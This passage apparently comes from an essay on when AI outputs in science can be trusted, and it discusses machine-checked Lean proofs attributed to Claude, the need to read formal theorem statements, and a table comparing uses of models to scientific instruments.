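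Anthropic also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside check of this version. The auditors rebuilt it separately, and it passed all three checking programs they used. They also read the formal statement to make sure it was about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class, so a proof about those would not have settled the question.

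That last step matters because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement in the file. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI released in October did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. The proofs in those files could still be valid, so someone has to read the statements to find the mismatch.

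Reading a statement is usually far easier than reading its proof. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Six checkers have passed it, and Novaknown reports that no human has read it. An earlier result was easier to follow. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how Claude raised the proven lower bound on the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied that proof and wrote a short version for experts, and two outside specialists examined the paper. Mathematicians therefore had both a machine-checked proof of the result and some idea why it was true.

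The checker is an instrument in Duede's theoretical sense. People wrote its rules, know why they are sound, and could apply any of them by hand. Several checkers with different code also provide the kind of convergence Hacking wanted from microscopes. Nobody has to know how often the model is right, because even if it had produced 999 bad proofs for every good one, the checkers would have rejected the bad ones and the good one would be just as certain.

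Few questions about the natural world have a check like this. A chemist can make and test a molecule a model proposes, but the test takes time and has errors of its own. No program can confirm the spin of Sagittarius A* from the network's output, so Doboszewski and Elder ask for agreement with independent methods.

The same model can have more than one use, and the comparison with instruments works better for some uses than for others.

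| Use | Example | Grounds for trust | How well the analogy fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Finding asteroid trails in old images | Tests on known cases, and people who look at each find | Well for what the model finds, less well for what it misses |
| Measuring device | Estimating a black hole's spin | Held-out tests, and agreement with methods that do not share the training data | Partly, because the training data affect the reading in ways that are hard to trace |
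| Simulator | Forecasting the weather | Past forecasts that came true | Well for ordinary weather, poorly for events more extreme than the training data |
| Adviser | Answering a question in words | The reader's own check of the argument, and knowledge of the model's usual faults | Poorly, because it is closer to testimony, but with nobody who vouches for the answer |
| Prover | Finding a counterexample to a conjecture | A proof checker, and a person who reads the statement | Very well for the checker; the model does not need it |
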